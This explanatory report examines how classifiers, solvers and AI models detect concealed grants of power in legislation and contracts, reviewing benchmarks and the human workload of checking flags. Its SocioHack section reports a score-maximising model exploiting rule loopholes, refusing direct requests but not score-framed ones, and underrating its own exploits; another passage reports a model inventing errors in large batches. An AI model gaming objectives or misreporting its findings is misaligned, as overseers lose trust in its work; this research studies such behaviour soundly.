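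This classifier counted words and pairs of words and ignored grammar. The researchers first removed very common words. Standard lists of these include "in" and "under", so the classifier might have missed the phrase "in or under" in the policing bill, which surprised the Lords committee. They then dropped rare terms, keeping only 1,278 of 79,088. If a drafter described a power in unusual terms, the classifier probably would not have counted them.

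The classifiers for constraints were worse. Franchino and colleagues judged that only 5 of 16 performed well. Word counts barely distinguish a rule that the Commission must consult a member state from a rule that a member state must consult the Commission, and there were very few training examples of some types of constraint.

A classifier can also mislabel a provision because an official's title is unfamiliar. The neural network in *Using Deep and Active Learning Classifiers to Identify Congressional Delegation* (Lerner and Spell, 2021) often mislabelled provisions about the Attorney General, because every other cabinet member in its training examples was a "Secretary". Lerner and Spell dealt with such gaps by having a person label the sections where the network's confidence was lowest. This works only when the network's confidence is low, and it might pass over a definition as ordinary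 as clause 2 with high confidence.

Large language models have learned from far more text, so they might cope better with unusual wording. Anastasopoulos and Lian tested several on a sample of 5,000 provisions from the same EU data. When a model flagged a provision as delegating, it was right only 6% to 34% of the time. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.91, but this must mostly reflect its success with provisions that granted nothing. Its precision on delegating provisions was 29%, so its F1 score for those provisions could not have exceeded 0.45 even if it had found every one.

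These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2025) gave further training to LegalBERT, a small model specialised in legal text, and tested it on landmark American laws. They reported high accuracy in the published version of the study, in *Delegation Across Democracies*.

In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) searched 20 Greek laws for ambiguities, including decisions left to ministers. They compared a language model with a fixed list of phrases. The model flagged 312 possible ambiguities and the list flagged 214. Experts have not yet checked these results, so the model's additional flags could be real ambiguities or false alarms.

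The best figures come from Japan, where drafters usually delegate in standard phrases such as "prescribed by a Cabinet Order". Fujita, Sawada and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Automatic Delegation Extraction in Japanese Law*, trained models to find these phrases and then the lower-level rules they refer to. Their best model found 94.7% of the phrases with a precision of 95.7%. At that rate it would miss about 1,100 of the 20,723 phrases in their data. They included only powers that officials had already used to make rules. They designed the system to help human annotators, who would make the final choice.

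### The Director bill, sentence by sentence

A reviewer who used Vannoni and colleagues' rules to search the Director bill for the Director's powers would find one of the four provisions.

| Provision | Result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 2 | No match, because the definition has no modal verb | The Director can make anyone an operator |
| Clause 41 | Permission for the Director to issue standards | "Operators" can include anyone |
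| Schedule 3, paragraph 9 | No match, because "prevails" has no modal verb | The Director writes the standards that prevail |
| Schedule 5 | No match, because "omit" has no subject | The legislature no longer has to approve designations |

Extending the rules to every subject would not help much, because they would then label "an operator must comply" as a delegation to the operator, even though the clause requires the operator to obey.

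Other programs might also recognise clause 2 or Schedule 3. But even a program that flagged all four provisions would list them separately, and a legislator would still have to work out that together they give the Director power over a newspaper.

### From flagged sentences to a power list

A power list is a table of every power that a text grants, with each power's holder, scope, conditions, duration and means of review. To fill it in, software would have to replace defined terms with their definitions, follow cross-references, and apply the bill's repeals to the Acts they change. The entry for clause 41 shows how much these steps add.

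| | Clause 41 alone | Clause 41 with the rest of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The Director | The Director |
| Scope | Operators | Anyone the Director designates, even where another Act conflicts |
| Conditions | The standard must be technical | The standard must be technical, but the legislature need not approve the designation |
| Duration | No end date | No end date |
| Review | None stated | None stated |

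Part of this is simple. A program could print clause 41 with the definition written out: "The Director may issue technical standards for any person who runs an electricity or water network, and for any other person whom the Director designates." Most legislators would see the problem at once. In *Power in Text*, Shaffer (2020) also went beyond single sentences, extracting networks of relations between institutions from American laws. Such a network might show that the bill would end the legislature's say in the Director's decisions. A general-purpose AI model could also try to combine the provisions, though only tests with planted defects would show how often it succeeded.

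A reviewer can then list the powers in the law before and after a bill or amendment, and compare the two lists.

| Type of change | Example | Difference between the lists |
|---|---|---|
| New holder | An amendment lets "a contractor acting for the Director" issue standards | The contractor appears as a second holder of the clause 41 power |
| Wider scope | An amendment adds the words on designation to clause 2 | The scope of clause 41 grows from network businesses to anyone |
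| Lost limit | Schedule 5 repeals section 12(3) | The legislature's approval disappears from every designation power the Director has |

In the second row, a comparison text would mark the new words in clause 2 but leave clause 41 unmarked. The power list would show that clause 41 now covers far more people. In the third row, the repealed section applied to designations "under any Act". Suppose a Reservoirs Act lets the Director designate land as a flood risk, which stops its owners from building there. The Director bill does not mention reservoirs, but after the repeal the Director could designate the land without a vote. A list that covered only the bill would miss this, so the software would need every Act that gives the Director a power to designate.

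The comparison also fails if the software did not recognise the limit. Vannoni and colleagues' rules can identify a constraint only if it contains a modal verb or a verb such as "prohibit" or "allow". Section 12(3), which says that no designation "takes effect until the legislature approves it", contains neither. A program using those rules would leave the legislature's approval off the first list, so it couldn't report that the approval was missing from the second.

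Reviewers should repeat the comparison on each new version of a bill. Lerner and Spell found that delegation tends to narrow as bills advance through Congress. A bill that gained new grants of power late in its passage would therefore be unusual and worth examining closely.

### Translating law into formal rules

A more ambitious approach is to translate the law into formal rules and give them to a solver, a program that searches for a situation in which all the rules hold and some further condition is true. The reviewer can then ask who can do what without whose consent. For the Director bill, the translation might contain these rules about any person *x*:

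- *x* is an operator if *x* runs a network or has a valid designation.
- *x* has a valid designation if the Director has sent *x* a notice and either the legislature has approved it or section 12(3) is no longer in force.
- *x* must obey every technical standard for operators if *x* is an operator.
- If *x* is an operator, a technical standard prevails over any inconsistent enactment that applies to *x*.

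Without having to guess which provisions to read together, the reviewer could ask the solver whether someone who runs no network might have to obey a standard that overrides another Act, without any approval from the legislature. With section 12(3) in force, the solver would find no such case, because the person could not be validly designated. After the repeal, it would find one and list the steps: the Director sends a notice and then issues a standard.

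Existing projects have translated parts of the law into code, mostly to calculate what people owe or should receive. One of the best known is Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux of Inria, a French public research institute, introduced with colleagues in 2021. A lawyer and a programmer work through the law together and write the code for each passage beside its text. The code can follow the structure of laws that state a general rule in one place and an exception in another. For example, a US tax rule lets people exclude up to $250,000 of the gain when they sell their home, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for many married couples. The programmer can write the second rule as an exception to the first, in the same order as the statute. When the team translated France's rules on family benefits, they found a bug in the official software.

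Tax and benefit rules suit this method because they depend largely on ages, dates and amounts of money. A word such as "reasonable" is much harder to translate. In the Director bill, the difficult word is "technical". The solver will find that the Director can regulate newspapers if the translator accepts any standard that the Director calls technical, and that the Director can't if the translator limits the word to engineering. Neither result predicts what a court would decide. A better translation would leave the question open, so that the solver reports that the Director has this power *if* a court accepts a rule about logging callers as technical.

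The translation also takes a lot of work. A lawyer and a programmer would have to agree on the meaning of every relevant provision, including those in older Acts, and do so again after each amendment to the bill. An AI model could do much of this faster, but the solver checks only the translation it is given. If the model left out section 12(3), the solver's output would show that the Director could already regulate newspapers before the repeal, and the reviewer would not learn that the bill had removed a safeguard.

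### Text written to avoid notice

Researchers built these tools to measure delegation or calculate entitlements in honestly drafted law. The syntax-based method of Franchino and colleagues relies on legislators writing in regular, precise language, which they normally have good reason to do. There seems to be no published test of any of these tools on text written to avoid notice.

A drafter might not need much skill to avoid detection. "The Director may designate any person as an operator" fits Vannoni and colleagues' pattern for a permission, but "'Operator' includes any person on the Director's list" fits none of their patterns. A drafter could also try different wordings until a program stopped flagging the power. Franchino and colleagues have released their annotated data and trained models, so other researchers can check and improve the work, but a dishonest drafter could also use them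 to practise avoiding detection.

Human coding is also a poor standard for this purpose, because the coders may have missed concealed grants in the laws they labelled. The scoring would then not penalize a program for missing the same grants, and would count them as false alarms if the program found them.

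## How well do AI models find defects planted in legal text?

In the closest published test, the best of six AI models found about one planted flaw in ten. Those models date from mid-2025, and their developers have since replaced them. No one appears to have published a test that asks a late-2026 model to find a grant of power planted in a bill or contract. The other evidence comes mostly from tests on general errors or from related tasks, such as predicting a missing clause.

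### Statutes altered to fail

Australia's constitution has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901. In 2017 it turned out that several politicians, including the deputy prime minister, had unknowingly broken the rule, and the resulting crisis lasted about 18 months. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) asked whether AI could discover flaws this damaging. They mainly worried that someone would exploit the flaws, but a reviewer needs the same skill to find and fix them.

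Volunteer lawyers made the test by choosing a statute they knew well, finding a clause on which much of the rest depended, and changing it slightly so that it still read naturally but no longer worked. Each alteration took three to ten hours. In one, the lawyers rewrote some definitions in a technical Act. The new definitions fitted the ordinary meaning of the words, and even lawyers who knew the Act a little might not have noticed anything odd. But the new definitions narrowed the duties and safeguards in the rest of the Act, so that it no longer prohibited conduct most people would expect to be illegal.

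The models received both the original Act and the altered one. They were told to act as reviewers for Australia's drafting office and to report serious failures, gaps or loopholes, but to ignore typing errors.

| Model | Flaws found | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.0% | ± 13.5 points |
| o3 | 6.7% | ± 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2% | ± 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.3% | ± 3.5 |
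| Claude Opus 4 | 2.2% | ± 3.4 |
| o4-mini | 1.9% | ± 2.8 |

The margins of error are too wide to rank the models, but all six clearly missed most of the flaws. This is a poor result because the models had both versions of the text. A person with a marked comparison of the two would only have had to work out the effect of the changed definitions.

The test was also easier than real review because the lawyers cut many of the statutes from hundreds of pages down to the sections a model needed to find the flaw. But the scoring accepted only one answer per statute, so a model that found a different but genuine problem got no credit. Sadler and Sherburn expected human experts to do much better but did not test any.

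An AI judge, o3, compared each response with the lawyers' answer. It agreed with human experts on all 25 responses they had graded, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A judge that is wrong 11% of the time would still get 25 in a row right about once in 20 attempts (0.89²⁵ ≈ 0.05), and that error rate would be higher than any model's score.

In Hohfeld's terms, the altered definitions gave people privileges by removing duties, rather than granting them powers. But finding these privileges takes the same work as finding the Director's power over newspapers, because in both cases the reviewer has to follow a defined term into the clauses that use it.

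### A model that flagged almost everything

Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Better Call CLAUSE*. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant nearly 24,000 flaws in more than 7,500 contracts from two public collections, CUAD and ContractNLI. The flaws were of five types: ambiguity, omission, misused terms, inconsistency, and structural faults such as a broken cross-reference. Each type came in two versions, one that conflicted with the law and one that conflicted with another part of the contract.

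The simplest task was to say whether a contract contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall above 90% for every kind of flaw in the CUAD contracts, but its accuracy was only about 48%, close to random guessing.

Both figures make sense if the model said yes to nearly everything. To check this, let *a* be the share of contracts with a planted flaw, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of unaltered contracts that the model wrongly flags. Then

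precision = *ar* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

accuracy = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*).

For ambiguities that conflict with the law, the model had a precision of 48.7%, an accuracy of 48.1% and a recall of 91.8%. These figures imply that out of every 1,000 contracts, about 495 had a planted flaw, and the model flagged about 454 of them. It also flagged about 478 of the 505 unaltered contracts, or 95%. A program that flagged every contract would have had an accuracy of about 49.5%, slightly better than the model's.

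The same calculation works for the other models.

| Model | Share of altered contracts flagged | Share of unaltered contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | 88% |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged altered contracts more often than unaltered ones, and only slightly more often. The same model had planted the flaws, which may have helped it detect them.

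Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct. The unaltered contracts were real agreements, and real agreements contain mistakes, as the landmines in government bonds showed. A strict lawyer might also have answered yes for many of them. Even so, the models' answers would be no more useful, because a reviewer who gets a yes for almost every contract still has to read them all.

The models also had to point to the flawed passages and explain what was wrong with them. Two AI judges gave the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but only about 2 for completeness. When a flaw conflicted with the law, even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. Showing the models a worked example made them miss fewer flaws but raise more false alarms.

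These were general errors, not grants of power, although an omission could enlarge a power by deleting a limit on it. Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested each flaw separately and left interacting flaws for future work. The Director bill would not fit their test, because its four provisions are consistent with one another.

### When the reviewer knows what to ask

Some tests include clauses that grant powers, but they tell the model what kind of clause to look for. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 19 models 102 real contracts and asked 41 standard questions about each. Several concerned powers, such as whether a party can end the contract without cause, terminate it if control of the other party changes, or audit the other party's books. The model had to quote the relevant clause in full or reply that there was none, which was the correct answer in about 70% of cases.

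GPT-4.1 mini did best, with an F1 score of 0.644. Liu and colleagues also reported an F2 score, which gives more weight to recall. If they calculated both scores over all the questions together, GPT-4.1 mini's recall was about 70% and its precision about 59%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same recall, but its precision was about 38%, because it more often quoted something when the right answer was "no related clause".

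Scores varied widely between types of clause, which the averages don't show. GPT-4.1 mini scored around 0.9 at finding which law governs a contract, but close to zero at finding uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a renewal. Missing the notice requirement could easily cost a business another year's fees.

A model can also learn to recognise a type of power without being asked about it. *Text to Trust* (2025) describes a classifier for unfair consumer terms that flagged a website's claim that it "may modify the terms at any time, at its sole discretion". That term grants real power, but it does so in very plain words. No standard question or list of unfair terms would prompt a reviewer to check whether a bill about water pipes lets an official regulate newspapers.

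In their Greek study of statutes, Antonakaki and Ioannidis used "executive delegation" as one of four labels for the ambiguities their model found. When they ran the same prompt three times on five of the laws, each label's share varied by no more than three percentage points. That shows the model was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes every time.

### What models put in and leave out

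The number of defects to find depends partly on how AI models draft. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small, cheap models write 22 types of contract clause for deals with businesses, consumers and governments. Each prompt tested for one of 34 possible failures, such as a missing exception. Three AI models then rated each clause on nine aspects of legal quality, and its worst rating became its final score, so good grammar could not make up for an unlawful term.

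Of 8,869 clauses, 23% were highly problematic or worse, and another 36% were ambiguous or risky. The share in the worst two categories ranged from 13% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Clauses for consumer contracts were the most likely to be highly problematic. Narayanan and Singh list unilateral modification rights, like the website's, among the main weaknesses of these clauses.

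This is some evidence that AI models write one-sided powers into contracts, but it doesn't show that they conceal them, because nobody tested whether customers would notice. The prompts were designed to provoke failures, so they probably produced more of them than ordinary requests would. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both one of the four drafters and one of the three judges, and people checked about a tenth of the clauses.

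AI has also done poorly at summarising bills. The Congressional Research Service, which summarises bills for Congress, tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. In June 2026 its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that less than 3% of the results met the service's standards, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

The figure is weak evidence of how well models find concealed powers. The service judged summaries on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, so a summary could fail because it was badly organised, even if it mentioned every power in the bill. Some of the models may have been up to two years old. Donfried was also asking for $1.6 million a year for better models and more staff, which gave her a reason to stress how badly the existing models had done.

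### Can an improbable clause give itself away?

A reviewer could look for clauses that don't belong, without knowing in advance what they might say. The results in *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) help to estimate how well this would work, although the study was about whether AI could help courts decide what a contract would have said about something it left out. Arbel and Hoffman withheld one clause of a real contract, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked readers which of four outcomes the clause required.

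Across three contracts, people without legal training chose correctly 55% of the time and lawyers 59%. Six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 88%. The same models scored 87% on 119 other contracts, most from 2026.

A reviewer could hide each clause in turn, ask a model what it expects there, and flag the clause if the real wording differs. This would be useful if the models' mistakes were mostly on unusual clauses. Arbel and Hoffman had another model sort the 119 hidden clauses by whether they followed the usual market or legal rule. The six models were right 93.6% of the time when the clause followed the rule and 59.8% of the time when it reversed the rule.

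Flagging every wrong prediction would therefore have caught about 40% of the unusual clauses and wrongly flagged about 6% of the ordinary ones. Judging from the overall average, about 22 of the 119 clauses were unusual. With a typical model, this method would have flagged about nine of those and six ordinary ones. A list of about 15 clauses is manageable, but a larger share would be false alarms if unusual clauses were rarer.

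Flagging only the clauses that every model fails on would make the flags more reliable. All six models failed on the same five clauses, each of which reversed a usual rule. A reviewer who flagged only those five would have flagged nothing but unusual clauses, but would have missed about 17 other unusual clauses.

One of the five was a grant of power that let a licence holder pass its rights on to anyone without asking the owner. Another power appeared in one of the original three contracts, between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company. If the tea company's forecasts left the manufacturer with unwanted bottles, the manufacturer could deliver them and charge either the current price or the cost of materials and storage. In 84 runs, the models correctly predicted that the tea company had to pay. They missed the manufacturer's choice of price in all 84, and in 81 they picked the fixed price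 stated elsewhere in the contract.

When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote the three contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%, because the models often kept predicting the usual outcome. This tendency is a weakness in a model used as a judge, but it could help a reviewer, who can compare the usual outcome with what the contract says.

One serious difficulty is that the models in the main experiments chose from four written answers, which a reviewer would not have. When Arbel and Hoffman asked models to reconstruct hidden clauses from 145 contracts in their own words, the models succeeded only 61% of the time. At that rate, many ordinary clauses would look surprising. The other serious difficulty is that a dangerous clause can be common. Most of the recent bonds that Scott and colleagues studied let the government correct errors in its own debt, and a model that had read many such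 bonds would predict that clause.

Defects would probably be even harder to find in bills. Most loan agreements resemble thousands of others, but few bills have a close precedent that a model could use to judge what the definition of "operator" should say.

### Models that search for loopholes

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, June 2026) appears to show far more skill. It introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated settings with rules, a goal and a score. Of these, 32 are based on real rules whose loopholes the authorities later closed, with the fixes left out. Another 20 have planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell the planted-loophole settings in fictional worlds.

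In each setting, a fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B, read the rules and wrote a plan to get the highest score it could. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. Gemini 3 Flash worked out what the plan would do in the simulation and scored it, and the researchers used the scores to train Qwen3-30B. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule to close it, so Qwen3-30B had to find another way to score well.

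Here, recall is the share of known fixes for which the model found the loophole that the fix closed. Precision is the share of the model's plans that used one of those loopholes. For comparison, Liu, Mou and colleagues also searched for loopholes without training the model.

| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, fictional versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
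| Training on the scores | 61% | 91% | 52% | 52% |
| Many separate attempts | 54% | 84% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompts that include the new rules | 43% | 79% | 46% | 51% |
| Combining and varying earlier plans | 53% | 79% | 52% | 59% |

Training gave the best results on real rules, but it did worse than two of the other methods on fictional rules and had no clear advantage on planted loopholes. This helps a drafting office, which could afford to run a model many times but probably not to train one for each bill.

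In one setting, the model played a traveller trying to reach a city as cheaply as possible. It planned to book a cheaper flight with a layover there, carry only hand luggage, and skip the last leg. It also advised against linking the booking to a frequent flyer account. Nine of the ten later fixes would have closed loopholes that this plan used.

The gap between 61% in *SocioHack* and 10% in *Legal Zero-Days* has several likely causes. The SocioHack model had many attempts, a score to improve, and several loopholes that would count, while the earlier models reviewed a long statute with one accepted answer. The real loopholes were also public knowledge, so Qwen3-30B may have read about some of them in training. It is less likely to have read about the planted ones, and it still found about half of them. Gemini 3 Flash matched plans to fixes, and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs.

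SocioHack also gave the model a goal, as an opponent would have. A reviewer could do the same by making the model the Director and rewarding it for controlling a newspaper, though nobody seems to have tried this. The loopholes in SocioHack mostly let people escape a rule or profit from it. Finding them is similar to finding hidden powers, but the study did not test whether a model can find a grant of power in the text of a law.

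Liu, Mou and colleagues found that the usual safeguards did little to stop the model.

- **Refusals.** The model often refused when they asked it directly for loopholes, but almost never when they asked it to maximise a score.
- **Self-criticism.** When they asked the model to judge the loopholes it had found, it called only 37% of them exploitative.
- **Penalties.** Multiplying the penalties in the scoring by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly changed recall.
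- **Changes to training.** In three high-stakes settings, the most effective change reduced recall from 70% to 57%.

The refusals could be especially inconvenient for honest reviewers, who are more likely to ask openly for loopholes than people trying to exploit them. The self-criticism result is another reason not to have a model review its own drafts.

### What newer models have shown

The latest models may well do much better on *Legal Zero-Days* than those of 2025, but nobody appears to have published scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 on that test, on CLAUSE or on ContractEval. The nearest result for a recent leading model is from Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), which tests models on research questions about US corporate tax. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 77.6%. That shows considerable legal ability, but each question specified what to work out, and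 a reviewer looking for a concealed power has no such guidance.

*Solving versus Verifying* (September 2026) tested six recent models on tax cases in which some of the stated facts contradicted each other. When asked to calculate the tax, the strongest models gave the answer for the original, consistent case and did not mention the contradiction. When asked to check the same facts, they reported it. This suggests that a drafting office should ask for a separate check, and not assume that a model would have mentioned a problem while drafting or summarising.

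The amount of text in one request also affects how many defects a model finds. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted errors in academic papers, including reversed meanings and absurd sentences, and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. The model found 50% of the errors when it read one paper at a time and 60% in small batches, a difference that could be due to chance. In large batches it found 2.8%, and it reported errors that were not in any of the papers, such as a "telepathic squirrel". An office that gave a model 20 bills at once would risk the same failure, although the study did not test legal texts.

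Newer tests are also closer to the way lawyers work. *ContractScrub* covers the final check of a contract for errors and inconsistencies. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) plants contradictions between distant sections of long documents, so that neither section looks wrong by itself. In a software licence, for example, one clause caps a party's liability and another removes the cap for data breaches. Like CLAUSE, both tests measure whether models find errors, not whether they find grants of power.

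Sadler and Sherburn suggested a better test, in which lawyers would write a complete new bill to fit an existing legal system and plant one or more flaws in the bill. To test for grants of power, they could write two versions of the Director bill, one that repeals section 12(3) of the Utilities Act and one that leaves it in force. Testers would give a model only one version, along with the Utilities Act, and ask whom the Director could regulate without the legislature's approval. Many such pairs would show how often models find a real power and how often they report one that isn't there.

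## Why do these checks fail when texts multiply?

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments during the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024). It had 68 attorneys in 2024, so each handled an average of about 760 texts over the two years, or three every two working days. Members introduced only 10,564 bills in the House in that time, so much of this work went into drafts the public never saw.

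The office's head, Warren Burke, told Congress that the number of attorneys rose from 47 in 2018 to 73 in April 2025, while their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1. The share with at least 30 years' service fell from 19% to 9%. Hiring makes the shortage worse for a while, because the attorneys who know a subject best have to train the newcomers. Experience helps reviewers recognise concealed grants, as Conrad's tax counsel did with section 222.

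### How much of the growth comes from AI?

Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026), which drew on interviews with eight current and former officials, is the source of the claim that repairing an AI draft can take longer than writing the bill from scratch. Politico also cited a 72% rise in requests to the office. That figure is correct but covers only the first 60 days of each Congress, with 3,271 requests in early 2023 and 5,623 in early 2025. The Next Web pointed to Burke's newer testimony, from March 2026, which compared the first 13 months and showed a rise of 5.7%, from 21,979 requests to 23,239. Without the first 60 days, requests fell by about 6%, from 18,708 to 17,616, so members seem to have sent their requests sooner rather than sent many more.

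Most of the growth in bills also came before chatbots. House members introduced 6,536 bills in 2015–16 and 9,709 in 2021–22, an increase that accounts for nearly four-fifths of the rise to 10,564. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in the last weeks of the second period. Bills may also need more detail since the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, a need that Burke said adds to the workload, according to Roll Call's *Congressional agencies look for boost amid government downsizing* (2025).

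TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes an older change in how Congress writes tax law. Until the mid-1990s, the House tax committee could settle a policy in outline before anyone wrote statutory text. Ward Hussey, the long-serving head of Legislative Counsel, questioned the staff about consequences and alternatives before drafting began. The committee then began to require statutory text earlier, and more of it came from outside groups.

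AI probably increases the hours each request takes more than the number of requests. Burke wrote in March 2026 that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", and that text from outside, whether written by a person or a computer, often takes much longer to review. Nobody has published timings, and only one anonymous adviser has compared repairing a draft with writing from scratch. If bills that would take ten hours to write take twelve to repair, the office has 20% more work from the same number of requests. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* adds that staff who draft with AI don't have to learn the issue as deeply, so an aide may not be able to tell the attorney why a definition is so broad.

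### Five grants in 20,000 clauses

A legislature might use an AI reviewer to reduce this burden. Suppose the reviewer reads 100 bills the size of the Director bill, or 20,000 clauses, and five of those clauses contain concealed grants. Its recall is 90%, and it wrongly flags 2% of sound clauses. On average it finds 4.5 of the five grants. It also raises about 400 false alarms, because 2% of 19,995 is 400. The precision is

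4.5 / (4.5 + 400) ≈ 0.011,

so about one flag in 90 is real. These error rates are generous, given how the models in the published tests performed. And even at 90% recall, the chance of finding all five grants is only 0.9⁵, or 59%.

A second stage of review removes most of the false alarms. The table is based on the assumptions that every reviewer, human or machine, has the same error rates as the first, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that a lawyer needs 30 minutes per clause to follow the definitions and look up other Acts.

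| Who reviews | Real grants found, out of 5 | False alarms left | Lawyer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 4.5 | 400 | 0 |
| One model, then a lawyer who checks its flags | 4.1 | 8 | 202 |
| Two models in turn, then a lawyer | 3.6 | Fewer than 1 | 6 |
| A lawyer who reads every clause | 4.5 | 400 | 10,000 |

In the second row, one lawyer works for five weeks and spends about 50 hours for each grant found. That is far better than 10,000 hours, or about six years' work. In the third row, the legislature saves 196 hours but loses about one more grant in ten, because each added stage can only discard flags and cannot recover a grant that an earlier stage missed.

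### Readers who rarely find anything

The lawyer's work in the second row is dull because 89 of every 90 flags are false. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images for weapons or tumours. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

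Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in one session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in the normal work, where cancer was rare, than in the session, where half the cases were cancers.

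People in these experiments mostly keep their ability to tell a target from a harmless object, but they change how much evidence they want before reporting a target, according to the review of earlier research in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). They may also stop searching sooner. The effect tends to be stronger when people learn after each image whether they were right. In one experiment on abnormal blood cells, this feedback made both novices and experts more reluctant to report a rare target, while neither group changed much without it.

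This distinction probably matters for legal review. A lawyer reading an unmarked bill gets hardly any feedback, because nobody reports a missed power until someone uses it. But a lawyer who checks flags learns every half-hour that another flag was false, and may come to expect the same of the next. About 1.1% of the flags are real, which is also close to the proportion in the laboratory. If the lawyer missed 30% of the real ones, the second stage would find 3.2 grants instead of 4.1.

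That 30% is only an illustration, because there seem to be no such experiments on lawyers reading bills or contracts. Someone searching for a gun knows roughly what it looks like and decides within seconds, while a lawyer has to work out what a clause would do. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in classic vigilance experiments vanished, whereas a mammogram stays in view until the reader moves on. A bill stays in view too, so a moment's inattention does less harm than deciding too early that a clause is fine. Even with images, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses when targets were rare, perhaps because the task was easy. Lawyers seem likely to show the same reluctance to report, but it could be much stronger or weaker.

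*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. A drafting office could imitate those bursts by planting defects in the texts its lawyers check. But in breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image, so the office might do as well by paying for a second reader.

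People can also rely too much on a machine's work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. That figure alone doesn't show whether the doctors missed errors because they trusted the AI or because they were in a hurry, and a message to a patient is much shorter than a bill. Still, a legislator who receives 404 flags may treat the other 19,596 clauses as safe, although they contain an average of half a concealed grant.

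### Splitting the text among readers

An office with too much to read usually divides the reading. Suppose ten lawyers take 30 pages each of the 300-page Director bill. The four provisions that together give the Director power over a newspaper would go to four different lawyers, and each could honestly report that nothing looked wrong. Dividing the 2004 spending package worked for Conrad because everything harmful in section 222 was in one paragraph.

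Overlapping assignments require much more reading. Having someone read each pair of 30-page parts together would take 45 assignments of 60 pages, or 2,700 pages in total. Covering every group of four parts would take 210 assignments and 25,200 pages, 84 times the length of the bill. Having one person follow "operator" through the whole bill and the Acts it repeals would take much less reading. Software that cuts a long bill into pieces before giving them to a model has the same problem as the ten lawyers, unless it also supplies the definitions and the repealed sections.

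### Long documents and missing words

A model that can take in the whole bill at once doesn't need it divided, but may read it less accurately. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 300 words a page, the Director bill would contain roughly 120,000 tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models at two lengths and found that median accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, though one model showed no drop. Most models also invented more answers as the text grew, so a longer bill could produce more false alarms as well as more misses.

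The position of the evidence matters too. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers, and two ordinary language models. All three made the least use of evidence near the middle of a text. A drafter who knew this might move a power from the last schedule to the middle of the bill. On another test, Jev was 93.5% accurate on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% accurate on texts of around 20,000 tokens.

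In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models such as GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 long lists of words, many of about 128,000 tokens, and asked for a run of words that met some condition. The leading models did well on several of the simplest versions, but worse when they had to compare neighbouring words or when the list contained runs that almost met the condition. Most models also lost accuracy when asked for every matching run instead of one, although each list contained only one and the right answer was the same. Opus 4.6 improved. Asking a model for every dangerous power in a bill resembles the harder versions, because the model must compare provisions and reject many harmless powers that look similar.

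Tests on word lists are an imperfect substitute for tests on long legal texts, which are scarce. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), a study of AI review of legal documents, looked for datasets that test whether a document supports a statement and found none with documents longer than about 12,000 tokens. The Director bill would be ten times that length.

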